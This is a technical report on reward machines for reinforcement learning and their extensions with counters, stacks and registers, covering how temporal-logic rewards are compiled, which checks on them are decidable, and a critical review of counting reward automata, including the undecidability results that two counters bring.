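# Reward machines and temporal-logic rewards with counters, stacks and numeric registers

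## Finite reward machines and the checks they allow

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error how to act. After each action the environment returns a number, the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase the total reward. A reward machine is one way to write the rule that produces these rewards. It is a finite automaton, a device with a fixed number of internal states, that reads the events of an episode step by step and gives rewards based on what has happened so far. Designers can draw a reward machine by hand or generate one from a formula of linear temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "eventually".

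A reward machine with a fixed number of states cannot express some easily described tasks, such as "deliver as many coffees as you collected letters". Researchers have therefore added counters, stacks, clocks and numeric registers. These additions make more rewards expressible and also affect which properties of a reward a computer can check before training.

### Markov decision processes and Q-learning

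The usual model of an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP), which Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) write in *Reward Machines* as a tuple ⟨S, A, r, p, γ⟩. S is a finite set of states, and A is a finite set of actions. p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, r(s, a, s′) is the reward for that step, and γ is a discount factor, greater than 0 and at most 1. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current step, not on earlier ones.

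A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent tries to maximize the expected discounted return, which is the average of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … over possible futures. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now counts for about 0.35.

Q-learning is a standard way of finding a good policy without knowing p. The algorithm keeps a table with one estimate q(s, a) for every state and action: the return from taking a in s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step from s to s′ with reward r, it moves the estimate a fraction α of the way towards what the step suggests:

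q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + α · (r + γ · max over a′ of q(s′, a′) − q(s, a))

If every state-action pair keeps occurring and α shrinks at a suitable rate, the table converges to the true values, and the best policy picks the action with the highest entry. The method is off-policy, meaning that it does not matter which policy generated the steps. One of the checks below depends on this property.

### Labels, machine states and a worked example

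For example, an agent may have to fetch a coffee and then take it to the office. Entering the office should earn 1 if the agent has already been to the coffee machine and 0 if it has not. When the environment state records only the agent's position, this reward is non-Markovian. No function r(s, a, s′) can express it, because the same step through the same door has to earn different amounts in different episodes.

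Toro Icarte and colleagues deal with this in two parts. A labelling function L takes one environment step (s, a, s′) and returns the set of named events that occurred in it, drawn from a finite list P that the designer has chosen. A reward machine then reads these sets. It is a tuple ⟨U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩:

- U is a finite set of machine states, and u₀ is the one in which every episode starts.
- F is a finite set of terminal states, which end the episode. It may be empty.
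- δᵤ takes a machine state and a set of events and returns the next machine state.
- δᵣ gives the reward. In a *simple* reward machine it returns a number for each machine state and set of events. In the general version it returns, for each machine state, a whole reward function on environment steps.

The general version matters when the reward also depends on physical details, such as a penalty on the force a robot applies to its joints. Definitions vary slightly between papers. *RM-VLM* (2026), for example, attaches the number to the pair of machine states before and after a step, and has an optional accepting state and an optional rejecting state, either of which ends the episode.

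For the coffee task, P = {coffee, office}. A simple machine for this task needs two ordinary states and one terminal state, t. Each cell of the table gives the next machine state and the reward.

| Machine state | coffee | office | neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| u₀ (no coffee yet) | u₁, 0 | u₀, 0 | u₀, 0 |
| u₁ (has coffee) | u₁, 0 | t, 1 | u₁, 0 |

Put this machine in the smallest building that makes sense: three cells in a row, with the coffee machine on the left, a hall in the middle and the office on the right. The agent starts in the hall and can move left or right, and a move into a wall leaves it where it is. Since the reward depends on the position and the machine state together, the natural thing is to treat the pair as the state. The MDP over such pairs is the product. Three cells times three machine states give nine pairs, but from the starting pair only five can ever occur:

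| Pair | move left | move right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (hall, u₀) | (coffee, u₁) | (office, u₀) |
| (office, u₀) | (hall, u₀) | (office, u₀) |
| (coffee, u₁) | (coffee, u₁) | (hall, u₁) |
| (hall, u₁) | (coffee, u₁) | (office, t), reward 1 |

The fifth pair is (office, t), where the episode ends. The pair (coffee, u₀) never occurs because entering the coffee cell always moves the machine to u₁, and the other three missing pairs are ruled out for similar reasons. Over the pairs in the table, the reward is Markovian again because it is given for one move from one pair. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that this holds in general. A policy over pairs achieves the same expected discounted return in the product as in the original environment with the machine attached, so Q-learning works unchanged on a table q(s, u, a). *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes the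 machine as keeping just enough memory to make the reward Markovian. It also notes a limit unrelated to memory, that an ordinary machine cannot represent a noisy reward because its outputs are fixed numbers.

A computer can prove things only about how the machine responds to labels. If the detector behind "coffee" fires on an empty cup, the machine gives reward for empty cups. Toro Icarte and colleagues assume perfect detectors and concede that this is unrealistic in many real problems. Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, also object that the user has to write a new labelling function for each environment and task.

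### From temporal logic to a machine

Drawing automata by hand gets tedious, and a formula is often easier to write. Linear temporal logic over finite traces, LTLf for short, describes finite sequences of event sets. It has the ordinary connectives (and, or, not) plus a few temporal operators:

- X φ: there is a next step, and φ holds there.
- φ U ψ: ψ holds now or at some later step, and φ holds at every step before that.
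- F φ: φ holds now or at some later step.
- G φ: φ holds from now to the end.

The coffee task is written F(coffee ∧ F office). Some formulas change meaning when the logic is restricted to finite sequences. De Giacomo and Vardi give the example of G F φ, "always eventually φ", in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*. It means that φ recurs forever on an infinite sequence, but only that φ holds at the last step of a finite one.

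A compiler turns a formula into a reward machine in three stages. First, it builds a nondeterministic automaton, which may be in several states at once. Each state is a set of obligations still open. The coffee formula gives three states: A, where the whole formula is open; B, where only F office is open; and C, where nothing is open. Reading "coffee" in A leads to A or B, because this coffee may or may not be the one that counts. Second, the compiler builds a deterministic automaton by treating each set of simultaneously possible states as one state. Of the eight subsets of {A, B, C}, only {A}, {A, B} and {A, B, C} are reachable, and they correspond to u₀, u₁ and t. Third, the compiler attaches the reward to every step that enters an accepting state, here {A, B, C}.

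Each of the first two steps can increase the size exponentially, so the worst case is doubly exponential (De Giacomo and Vardi, *Synthesis for LTL and LDL on Finite Traces*). Ignoring constants, a formula of length 5 could need 2³² states, over four billion. According to *DeepDFA* (2026), however, the resulting automaton is "often quite small in practice", and the coffee formula is a fair example. The worst-case size also depends on the style of the formula. De Giacomo et al. (2020), in *Pure-past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, show that formulas whose operators look only backwards in time avoid one of the two exponential increases, provided the designer writes them that way from the start. The two styles can express the same properties, but converting a backward-looking formula into an equivalent ordinary LTLf formula takes a lot of computation.

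Once the agent has delivered its coffee, F(coffee ∧ F office) stays true for the rest of the episode, so a machine that keeps running gives the reward again at every step. *LTL and Beyond* (Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2019) avoids this by adding a clause to its version of the task, requiring that after getting the coffee, the agent is at the office only at the final step. The formula is then true only at the step when the coffee is delivered. Mistakes like this are a good reason to check even short rewards automatically.

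The compiler turns every LTLf formula, however long, into a deterministic finite automaton. These automata recognise exactly the regular languages, the sets of sequences that regular expressions can describe, so no LTLf formula can define a reward outside that class. De Giacomo and Vardi's survey of the logic shows that LTLf covers only the smaller class of *star-free* regular expressions and cannot express "the sequence has even length". A reward machine with two states can track even length by switching back and forth, and can reward every second coffee in the same way. The survey also proposes an extension, LDLf, which puts regular expressions inside the temporal operators and covers all regular languages without raising the complexity of satisfiability.

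Specifications over infinite sequences, such as "visit the charging point again and again forever", need other automata, but the approach is similar. In *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, Shao (2025) writes that most methods turn the formula into an automaton, build its product with the environment, and then construct a reward function for that product. Properties that a finite prefix can definitively violate, and those that a finite prefix can definitively fulfil, still compile to ordinary finite automata.

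### Building the product and finding earnable rewards

Five operations on a reward specification recur in this literature. This report calls them all checks, though some also help with training. The five are building a finite product, deciding whether a reward is earnable, computing the best probability of reward, combining specifications or deciding equivalence and inclusion between them, and making counterfactual updates. A problem is decidable if some algorithm always halts with the right answer. For finite machines, all five are decidable or directly computable, and most take little computation once the machine is available. The checks establish what a specification rewards, but people must still judge whether that is what the designer meant. Toro Icarte and colleagues say that reward machines do not in general solve the problem of badly designed rewards.

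The product is built first because the next two checks run on it. If the environment has n states and k possible transitions, and the machine has m states, the product has at most n·m states and k·m transitions. An environment of 10,000 states with a four-state machine therefore gives at most 40,000 pairs. An algorithm that starts from the initial pair and adds successors as it finds them builds only the reachable part, which is five of the nine pairs in the coffee example. The increase in size is a problem only when the machine is large, which happens mainly when the formula it was built from is large.

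A reward is earnable if at least one possible behaviour in the environment would collect it. To check this, one draws the product as a graph, with an arrow for every transition that has a nonzero probability, however small, and searches from the start for an arrow that gives the reward. The search handles each arrow at most once, so its running time is linear in the size of the product, and the path it finds is an example behaviour that the designer can read. If the office door in the three-cell building were bricked up, the search would visit every reachable pair without finding a reward, and no amount of training could earn one.

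One can also check, without considering an environment, whether any sequence of events earns the reward. For a machine, this means searching its graph. For a formula, it is the satisfiability problem, which De Giacomo and Vardi's survey classifies as PSPACE-complete, so an algorithm can solve it with a moderate amount of memory but may need exponential time. The algorithm saves memory by generating automaton states one at a time during the search instead of storing the whole automaton.

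### The best probability of reward

An earnable reward may still be a long shot. The best probability of reward is the highest probability with which any policy can collect it. To make the example less trivial, put a fragile vase by the office door. A move right from the hall now reaches the office with probability 0.9 and breaks the vase with probability 0.1, which ends the episode without reward. Let x be the best probability from (hall, u₁) and y the best probability from (coffee, u₁). In each pair the agent takes the better of its two moves:

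x = max(0.9, y)  and  y = max(x, y)

The best probability is always the smallest solution of the equations, which here is x = y = 0.9. The equations also have the solution x = y = 1, but it is wrong because it corresponds to an agent that walks back and forth between the hall and the coffee machine forever, never losing its chance to deliver but never delivering anything.

Linear programming and value iteration both find it. Linear programming minimises the sum of the unknowns subject to one inequality per action. Here the inequalities are x ≥ 0.9, x ≥ y and y ≥ x, and the result is exactly 0.9. In general, one first sets the unknown to zero for every pair from which the previous check's search finds no route to the reward. Value iteration starts with 0 everywhere except at the target and recomputes each entry from its successors until the values settle, which here takes a few sweeps.

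Linear programming is the better method in theory because it is exact and runs in polynomial time, but *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024) reports that it often falls behind other approaches beyond a few thousand states. *Convex-Analytic View of Query Selection for Safety Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) reports that value iteration can need exponentially many iterations in the worst case but often beats general-purpose linear-programming solvers on common verification benchmarks.

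Value iteration that starts from 0 approaches the answer from below, and a small change between sweeps does not prove that the answer is near. *Learning Algorithms for Verification* notes that until about a decade earlier the popular tools had no sound rule for when to stop. The fix is to compute an upper bound as well. In the vase example, an upper bound that starts at 1 for x and y stays at 1, so the algorithm must first merge the loop between hall and coffee machine into a single state.

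The complexity is higher when measured against the original formula. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021) gives the overall complexity for the specification logic of PRISM, a widely used checking tool, as polynomial in the size of the MDP and doubly exponential in the formula. The same double exponential arose in the compiler.

### Equivalence, inclusion and combination

Suppose a colleague writes the coffee task as F coffee ∧ F office, which requires getting a coffee and visiting the office in either order. To check whether this rewards the same behaviour as F(coffee ∧ F office), we can run both automata side by side on the same events. The original has three states and the colleague's has four (nothing yet, coffee only, office only, both), so there are twelve pairs, of which five are reachable. In one of the five, the colleague's automaton accepts and the original does not.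 The sequence "office, coffee" leads to this pair, so the colleague's version rewards an agent that visits the office before getting a coffee. In no reachable pair does the original accept and the colleague's reject, so the colleague's formula rewards every sequence that the original does, and some others.

That search decides equivalence (whether the two specifications reward the same behaviours) and inclusion (whether one rewards everything the other does). For machines with m₁ and m₂ states, it visits at most m₁·m₂ pairs, and it gives a counterexample whenever the answer is no. For reward machines with numeric outputs, the search is instead for a reachable pair of states in which the two machines give different rewards for the same set of events. For two LTLf formulas, inclusion is logical implication, which is PSPACE-complete, like satisfiability. Without the environment, the answer covers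 all conceivable event sequences. Running the environment alongside as a third component restricts the answer to sequences that can happen. For example, the two formulas above are equivalent in a building where the only way to the office leads past the coffee machine.

The same construction combines several specifications. Camacho and colleagues compile each formula φ₁ to φₙ, which has its own reward, into an automaton with mᵢ states and run all the automata in parallel. The combined machine outputs the sum of the rewards whose automata currently accept, and has at most m₁ × … × mₙ states. Ten three-state automata could therefore produce 59,049 states. Often many of these combinations are unreachable, and an algorithm can shrink each deterministic automaton on finite sequences to the smallest equivalent one. *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (2026) attributes drastic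 practical speed-ups to this minimisation in the neighbouring problem of synthesising controllers from formulas.

### Counterfactual updates

The fifth operation needs experience but no model of the environment. Suppose the agent enters the office before it has any coffee. Ordinary Q-learning on the product learns only that this step earned no reward in machine state u₀. But the designer's machine is available as code, so one can compute that the same step in u₁ would have earned a reward of 1 and ended the episode. Toro Icarte and colleagues use this idea in an algorithm called counterfactual experiences for reward machines. After each real step from s to s′ under action a, it performs one Q-update for *every* machine state ū, using the reward and next machine state that the machine would have produced from ū.

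Learning from made-up steps keeps Q-learning's guarantee of an optimal policy for the product. The environment's transition probabilities do not depend on the machine state, so these steps have the same distribution as real ones, and Q-learning can use them because it is off-policy.

The experiments used a known machine and exact labels. In one task, a simulated two-legged robot, HalfCheetah, ran back and forth between two points and earned a reward for each lap. With counterfactual updates it reached about nine laps per 1,000-step episode, while the baseline, an off-policy deep learning algorithm run directly on the product, did no better than random behaviour after 30 million steps. The second task was a straight run past a chain of checkpoints with a single reward at the end. There the updates helped only in some runs, because imagining a different checkpoint state seldom turns an unrewarded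 step into a rewarded one.

The algorithm makes one update per machine state at each step, which increases runtime. On a small grid-world office with one task, the average runtime rose from 2.5 to 11.9 seconds. With several tasks at once, the algorithm updates the states of all their machines, and on a crafting game the runtime rose from 1.3 to 49.2 minutes. Parallel hardware offsets part of the increase. However, looping over every machine state requires the number of states to be finite.

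### Where finite memory runs out

All five checks depend on that finite list, which also limits what a machine can reward. Suppose a strict version of the task from the beginning gives a reward of 1 exactly when the agent has collected N letters and then delivered N coffees, for any N ≥ 1, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a reward machine with m states rewards an agent once it has delivered as many coffees as it has collected letters, and not before. If the agent collects m + 1 letters in a row, the machine must be in the same state after i letters as after j letters, for some i < j, because it has only m states. If i coffees follow the i letters, the machine must give the reward at the last coffee. If i coffees follow the j letters instead, the machine starts from the same state and reads the same events, so it gives the reward at the same point, even though the agent has delivered fewer coffees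 than letters. Hence no finite reward machine can perform this check. The argument assumes that the environment state does not include the tally. If it does, the designer can read the tally from there.

A finite reward machine can count up to any limit fixed in advance, and it can count in cycles, as in "every second coffee". Toro Icarte and colleagues give counting how often the agent has reached a state as an example of what reward machines cannot express, and *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) also lists counting among the behaviours beyond them. Taken literally, these claims are a little too strong. For at most K letters, 2K + 2 states suffice for the task above: K + 1 for the letters collected so far, K − 1 for the coffees still owed, one for success and one for failure. With K = 100 that is 202 states. A fixed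 horizon, meaning a maximum number of steps per episode, also caps N, but no finite machine can handle every N with one set of states.

### Counters, stacks and registers

In automata theory, the Chomsky hierarchy sorts sets of event sequences by the weakest device that can recognise them. The lowest level contains the regular languages, which finite automata can recognise. Above them are the context-free languages, for which an automaton needs a stack, then the context-sensitive languages, and finally everything that a general-purpose computer with unlimited memory can recognise. Toro Icarte and colleagues closed their paper by suggesting that reward machines might be extended to higher levels of this hierarchy. Above the lowest level, the number of machine states no longer describes the memory. The memory is described by the configuration, which is the control state together with the current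 contents of the counters, stack or registers, and there may be infinitely many configurations.

A counter is a whole number that a transition can raise or lower by one. A transition may also have a zero test, which checks whether the counter equals zero. For the strict letter task, the machine adds one for each letter, subtracts one for each coffee, and gives the reward when the counter returns to zero, so two or three control states are enough for every N. Machines with one counter and zero tests recognise a class of languages strictly between the regular and the context-free languages. With a second such counter, they are as powerful as Turing machines, and general questions about their behaviour are undecidable.

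A stack is a pile of symbols on which the machine can add, read and remove only the top item, so it stores order as well as quantity. Suppose an agent must pass through a series of coloured doors, ring a bell, and return through the same colours in reverse. A counter can check that the number of doors matches, but checking the colours requires a stack. The machine pushes each colour on the way out, then pops and compares on the way back. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a stack to a reward machine. The bell marks the turning point. Without such an event, a stack automaton has to guess where the way back begins, which a deterministic one cannot do because it has only one possible move at each step. Deterministic automata with one stack recognise the deterministic context-free languages, a strictly smaller class than the context-free languages.

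A register stores a value from the environment, such as a distance, a temperature or a parcel's identity number, for comparison with a later value. The task "Come back to within a metre of where you started" needs a register. The Chomsky hierarchy is a poorer guide to register machines, because it classifies sequences over a finite alphabet, and measurements come from an infinite one. The power of a register machine depends mostly on the permitted operations. If the machine may only store a value and test a later one for equality, it is fairly easy to analyse. If it may add one to a register and test for zero, the register is a counter, and with two counters the undecidable problems return. A clock is a register that tracks elapsed time, and the machine may only reset it or compare it with a constant.

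## Counters in counting reward automata

The strict letter task needs one counter. In *Counting Reward Automata*, Bester, Rosman and colleagues (2023) let a reward machine have any fixed number of counters. They claim that such a machine can express every reward that a formal language can describe, and that the added power does not make the machine more complex. Both claims need qualifying, and with the added power, most of the checks that designers can use on finite machines no longer work.

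### The definition

A counting reward automaton with k counters is a tuple ⟨U, F, Σ, Δ, δ, λ, u₀⟩. U, u₀ and F are the control states, the initial state and the terminal states, as in a reward machine. Σ contains every possible set of events, and Δ contains the reward functions that the machine may output. The remaining two parts are functions:

- δ takes the control state, the current set of events and the result of a zero test on each counter. It returns the next control state and a whole number to add to each counter.
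- λ takes the same three inputs and returns the reward function for the step. In the "constant" version, which is enough for everything below, it returns a number.

The zero test maps each counter to 0 if it is empty and to 1 otherwise. Counters at 5 and 0 give (1, 0), and so do counters at 500 and 0, so δ can never depend directly on how large a counter is. All counters start at 0 and cannot go negative. An ordinary reward machine is the special case in which every transition adds 0 to every counter.

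δ and λ also accept the empty string, written ε, in place of a set of events. The end of this section covers the problems caused by the silent moves this allows.

### Two A's, a B and two C's

The running example takes place on a small grid where some cells carry letters. The cell marked A turns into B after the agent has visited it N times, and N varies between episodes. The agent has to visit A until it changes, then B once, and then C exactly N times. *Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, 2024), a master's thesis that expands the earlier paper, lists the edges of a machine for this task. The machine has two control states. In u₀ it counts the A's, and in u₁ it counts back down on the C's. With N = 2 it runs as follows.

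| Event | What the machine does | Configuration afterwards | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (start) | | u₀, counter 0 | |
| A | adds 1 | u₀, counter 1 | 0 |
| A | adds 1 | u₀, counter 2 | 0 |
| B | changes state, because the counter is positive | u₁, counter 2 | 0 |
| C | subtracts 1 | u₁, counter 1 | 0 |
| C | subtracts 1 | u₁, counter 0 | 0 |
| anything | ends the episode, because the counter is zero | terminal | 1 |

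The edge in the last row depends only on the counter, and the published learning algorithm applies δ exactly once per environment step, so the reward arrives one step after the final C. If the time limit ends the episode at that C, the agent gets no reward. Treating the edge as a silent move would deliver the reward on time, but the algorithm does not support silent moves.

The edge list also contains a mistake, or is at least too permissive. In u₀, any event other than A or B, including C, leaves the configuration unchanged. The C cell is open from the start, so an agent that visits C, A, B, C and takes one more step earns the reward, although that sequence does not have the required form.

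### A product with bounded counters

The product with a counting automaton may be infinite, because a counter has no largest value, but a Q-table has to be finite. Bester and colleagues therefore assume episodes of at most H steps. If no transition adds more than m to a counter, no counter can exceed Γ = H · m. The product then has at most

|S| · |U ∪ F| · (Γ + 1)ᵏ

states, where S is the set of environment states. For the machine above and episodes of 100 steps, Γ is 100, which gives 3 × 101 = 303 configurations per environment state. A second counter would raise this to 3 × 101² = 30,603.

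Their algorithm, counterfactual Q-learning, extends counterfactual updates from machine states to configurations. After each real step, it loops over every combination of non-terminal control state and counter value up to Γ. For each one, it computes the next configuration and reward and updates the corresponding table entry. The example needs 202 updates per step.

Suppose the agent happens to reach C at the start of its first episode, with the machine in u₀ and the counter at 0. The real step earns no reward, but the imagined step from (u₁, 0) ends the episode with a reward of 1, so the table has a nonzero entry after a single step. On a later visit, the imagined step from (u₁, 1) to (u₁, 0) passes some of that value back, and further visits spread it to higher counter values in the same way. The agent therefore learns the last part of the task long before it completes the first part.

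The convergence proof carries over from finite machines, but the pseudocode doesn't handle the top of the counter range. Reading an A with the counter at Γ leads to Γ + 1, which has no table entry, so an implementer has to skip or clip the update. Bester and colleagues suggest looping only over counter values that have already occurred, which avoids most of the computation.

### Three control states or 363 configurations

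A larger example uses the grid-world office familiar from work on reward machines. A random number of letters waits in the mail room. The agent has to collect all of them, make one coffee for each person who has mail, and deliver everything. Breaking a decoration or getting the number of coffees wrong ends the attempt. The machine has three control states (collecting, making coffee, delivering) and two counters, one for mail and one for coffees, and it works unchanged for any amount of mail.

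With at most 10 letters, each counter takes 11 values, so there are 3 × 11 × 11 = 363 configurations for each environment state. Some never occur. For example, the coffee counter stays at 0 while the agent is still collecting mail, so only 11 of the 121 counter combinations are possible in that control state. Someone who does not know the limit of 10 and relies on Γ for a 100-step episode has to allow for 30,603 configurations for each environment state.

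A finite reward machine for the same limit needs at most one state per configuration, which is 363 plus any terminal states. Bester proves more generally that, when episodes have a maximum length, a finite machine with (Γ + 1)ᵏ times as many states can emulate any counting reward automaton with k counters. Either way, the Q-table has the same number of entries and the loop over counterfactual updates has the same number of iterations.

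Three control states replace 363, which makes the machine easier to write and read. But the claim that expressiveness adds no complexity is true only of the diagram, not of what the learner has to store and update.

The thesis goes further and concludes that finite machines are harder to specify "in all cases". The proof compares the counting automaton with the particular emulating machine Bester constructs, which may be far from the smallest. If a counter that never changes is added to the three-state coffee machine, the construction multiplies its states by Γ + 1, although the original three-state machine is still sufficient.

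Bester also compares the cyclomatic complexity (the number of independent paths through a program) of the code that builds each kind of machine, and finds it much higher for the finite machines. But for the 2023 paper, he and his co-authors built their finite machines from a general template that takes the limit as a parameter, so one short program works for any limit.

He calls the emulating machines "nearly impossible to verify for correctness" because of their size. That is fair for verification by hand, but a program can search 363 states quickly. By contrast, no program can verify every machine with two unbounded counters, as shown below.

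### The experiments

One of the 2023 paper's three experiments used the letter grid with a slightly longer task of N A's, then B, then C, then N D's. Averaged over 40 independent trials, the counting automaton needed fewer environment steps to learn a policy that solved the task than finite reward machines with counterfactual updates, both with and without reward shaping. Reward shaping adds small extra rewards for progress in a way that leaves the best policies unchanged.

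The comparison favours the counting automaton, though, because the finite method used a separate machine for each value of N and so had to learn a separate policy each time, while the counting automaton learned a single policy for all values. One finite machine covering every N up to a limit would also have shared experience across those values.

The thesis contains this fairer comparison, on the version of the task with N A's, a B and N C's. With 100 runs per method, 100,000 steps per run and N drawn evenly from 1 to 3, counterfactual Q-learning and its finite counterpart give nearly identical curves, both well ahead of plain Q-learning. Bester also proves that the two must be equally sample-efficient when episodes have a maximum length, because they make the same updates under different names. The advantage in the 2023 experiment therefore came from how the finite baseline was split up.

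On the office grid, Bester and colleagues ran 5 trials and reported that the counting automaton learned significantly faster than the finite machines in all cases. The thesis did not reproduce this result either. With 100 runs and one to three letters per episode, the finite and counting methods again performed alike, and both beat plain Q-learning. With at most three letters, the office machine has 3 × 4 × 4 = 48 configurations, so these experiments only test counting up to three. How learning behaves when counters grow into the hundreds is still an open question.

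In the third experiment, ChatGPT turned an English description of a task, collecting exactly one letter and delivering it without breaking a decoration, into a formal language and then into an automaton. It described a small finite automaton correctly, though it announced three states and listed four, the last being a trap state for mistakes. A deep Q-network, which replaces the Q-table with a neural network, then learned the task in 10 trials of 12,000 steps. Counting and finite methods did about equally well, as expected, because the task is regular and the counters never change. The experiment is some evidence that a language model can write a simple reward specification, but it does not test counters.

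The thesis adds a harder control problem, in which the agent steers a puck that has to stay close to three moving targets in turn, each for the same number of steps, while avoiding an enemy. Three counters hold the remaining steps for each target. Over 10 runs with frequent, informative rewards, the new algorithm did about as well after 100,000 steps as the finite version did after 400,000. But it performed four times as many gradient updates per step, which a finite machine could do too.

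The compact diagram did help with reward shaping. Shaping rewards that Bester derived from the structure of the counting automaton improved learning on both grids. The standard shaping method for finite machines failed to find solutions when applied to the much larger emulating machines.

### Two counters and the halting problem

All of this relies on a limit on episode length. Without one, just two counters make it impossible to check even whether a reward can be earned.

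Take an environment with one state and one action. Every step leads back to the same state and emits the event "tick". Then take any program for a two-counter machine, which is a numbered list of instructions of three kinds:

- add 1 to a given counter and go to a given instruction;
- if a given counter is zero, go to one instruction, and otherwise subtract 1 and go to another;
- halt.

The counting reward automaton has one control state per instruction and carries out one instruction per tick. The transition function δ can do this because each step requires only the control state and the zero test. When the automaton reaches "halt", it gives a reward of 1 and enters a terminal state. Every other step gives a reward of 0.

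The only possible behaviour in this environment is a sequence of ticks. The reward can be earned if and only if the program halts. Two-counter programs can simulate any Turing machine, a textbook result that Bester and colleagues use to justify their claim about expressiveness. An algorithm that could decide whether the reward can be earned would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

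Two counters are enough to simulate a Turing machine. The machine's tape can be treated as two stacks, one on each side of the reading head. A stack of binary digits can be stored as a number. Pushing a digit doubles the number and possibly adds 1, and popping halves it. A counter can be doubled or halved by repeatedly subtracting from it and adding to a spare counter. This takes three counters, one for each stack and one spare. To reduce these to two, one counter holds all three values a, b and c as the single number 2ᵃ3ᵇ5ᶜ, where adding 1 to b means multiplying by 3, and the other serves as workspace. The simulation is extremely slow, but its speed does not affect decidability.

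The same construction shows that most of the other checks are undecidable. The best probability of reward is 1 if the program halts and 0 if it does not, so no algorithm can approximate it to within 0.4. Equivalence is undecidable because the automaton is equivalent to one that never gives reward if and only if the program runs for ever. Simplifying the environment does not help, since it already has only one state and no randomness.

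Two counting automata can still be combined by running them side by side, with their control states paired and their counters pooled. Counterfactual updates also still work for any particular configuration, because each update applies δ and λ only once. However, the learner no longer has a finite list of configurations to loop over.

### What one counter keeps

Earnability is decidable with a single counter, at least without probabilities.

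Let n be the number of pairs of environment state and control state, plus one extra state that empties the counter after the reward. (A transition that adds 3 counts as three transitions that add 1, with intermediate states.) We want to know whether some path leads from the start, with the counter at 0, to the extra state with the counter at 0 again. Suppose the shortest such path climbs higher than n². For each positive level up to the peak, consider the pair in which the path last leaves that level before the peak and the pair in which it first returns to it afterwards. There are only n² combinations of such pairs, so two levels must share one. Removing the climb between those two levels and the matching descent leaves pieces that join into a path. The middle piece moves down, but its counter values stay positive, so every zero test gives the same result as before. The new path is shorter,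 which is a contradiction.

A search can therefore ignore counter values above n². On a grid of 20 cells with a two-state machine, n is 41, so the search covers at most 41 × 1,682 = 68,962 configurations. The finite case has only 40 pairs, but a computer can still search this many configurations easily.

*Shortest paths in one-counter systems* (2015) gives a lower bound of order n² on the length of the shortest path, where n is the number of control states. For example, suppose a machine can leave its counting-up loop only when the number of letters is a multiple of 10, and gives a reward only if the number of coffees is a multiple of 11. Its first reward comes after 110 letters and 110 coffees, although it has only about two dozen control states.

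Long paths can have a simple form. *Equivalence of Deterministic One-Counter Automata is NL-complete* (Böhm, Göller and Jančar, 2013) shows that at least one of the shortest paths on which the counter stays positive always consists of a short beginning, a short loop repeated some number of times and a short ending. A checker can report such a path to the designer as "do this, repeat that 110 times, then do this".

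Equivalence is harder to decide because running two machines side by side produces a pair of counters that may take infinitely many values. Valiant and Paterson showed in 1975 that equivalence of deterministic one-counter automata is decidable, with a running time that grows faster than any polynomial. Böhm and colleagues improved this to the best possible bound by proving the problem NL-complete, which puts it in the same complexity class as finding a route through a finite graph. They also showed that if two automata differ, some sequence of polynomial length tells them apart. They chose not to calculate the polynomial, so the theorem does not give a running time for a practical search.

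Their theorem concerns automata that permit or refuse sequences, but it also applies to rewards. We can combine each set of events with a number into one symbol, which the automaton permits only if the number is the reward it would give. Two reward specifications are then equivalent exactly when their automata permit the same sequences. Comparing the letter machine with a strict version of it this way would find a sequence on which they differ, such as "C, A, B, C" followed by one more step.

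Inclusion is undecidable even when each machine has only one counter. Let the agent's actions be the individual steps of a two-counter program, including claims such as "the first counter is zero", and let each action emit its own name as an event. Machine P checks the order of the steps and tracks the first counter. It gives a reward at "halt" if the order was right and every claim about the first counter was true. Machine Q tracks the second counter and gives a reward at "halt" if some claim about the second counter was false. Then Q rewards every sequence that P rewards unless some sequence ending in "halt" follows the program's order and makes only true claims about both counters. Such a sequence is a complete halting run, so deciding inclusion would again solve the halting problem.

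The same argument shows that no algorithm can decide in general whether an agent could earn two different one-counter rewards in one episode. Adding two one-counter rewards together produces a two-counter machine, even if a designer has checked each one separately. Computing the best probability of earning a one-counter reward requires other methods, which arise in connection with recursive decision processes.

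### Silent moves and rewards that never arrive

A silent move lets the machine change its configuration without reading an event, so several moves can happen within one environment step. Deterministic automata normally allow a silent move only where no ordinary move is possible, so that there is never a choice. The definition of counting reward automata has no such rule. It gives δ a value for both ε and every set of events in the same situation, and does not specify which one applies.

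Even with the rule added, a machine can get stuck in a loop of silent moves. For example, after reading "coffee", it might enter a control state whose only move is silent, adds 1 to the counter and returns to the same state. The environment has finished its step, but the machine repeats this move forever, so the agent never receives the reward for that step.

With a single counter, a designer can detect and remove such loops. Böhm and colleagues use a form of one-counter automaton that reduces all silent activity after an event to at most one reset, which sets the counter to zero and chooses the next state based on the remainder when the old value is divided by a fixed number. With two counters, no algorithm can detect such loops in general, because the machine can silently run an entire two-counter program after the first event and give the first reward only if the program halts.

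Silent moves also allow counters to exceed the bound Γ. Suppose the first event puts 1 into one counter. On every later event, the machine silently moves the content into the other counter, adding 2 for each 1 it removes. After ten events the value is 2⁹ = 512. The formula gives Γ = 10 × 2 = 20, so the product has no states for most of the values that occur.

In the thesis, Bester narrows the original claim from all Turing-recognisable languages to decidable ones. The correction was necessary because any machine for a recognisable but undecidable language must run forever on some sequences outside the language, so it never outputs the reward of 0. But the thesis keeps both ε and Γ, and the designer still has no general way to test whether a particular machine always halts. Bester also recommends counters because the machine updates once after each interaction with the environment, but the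 theorem he cites about the power of two counters assumes unlimited computation time.

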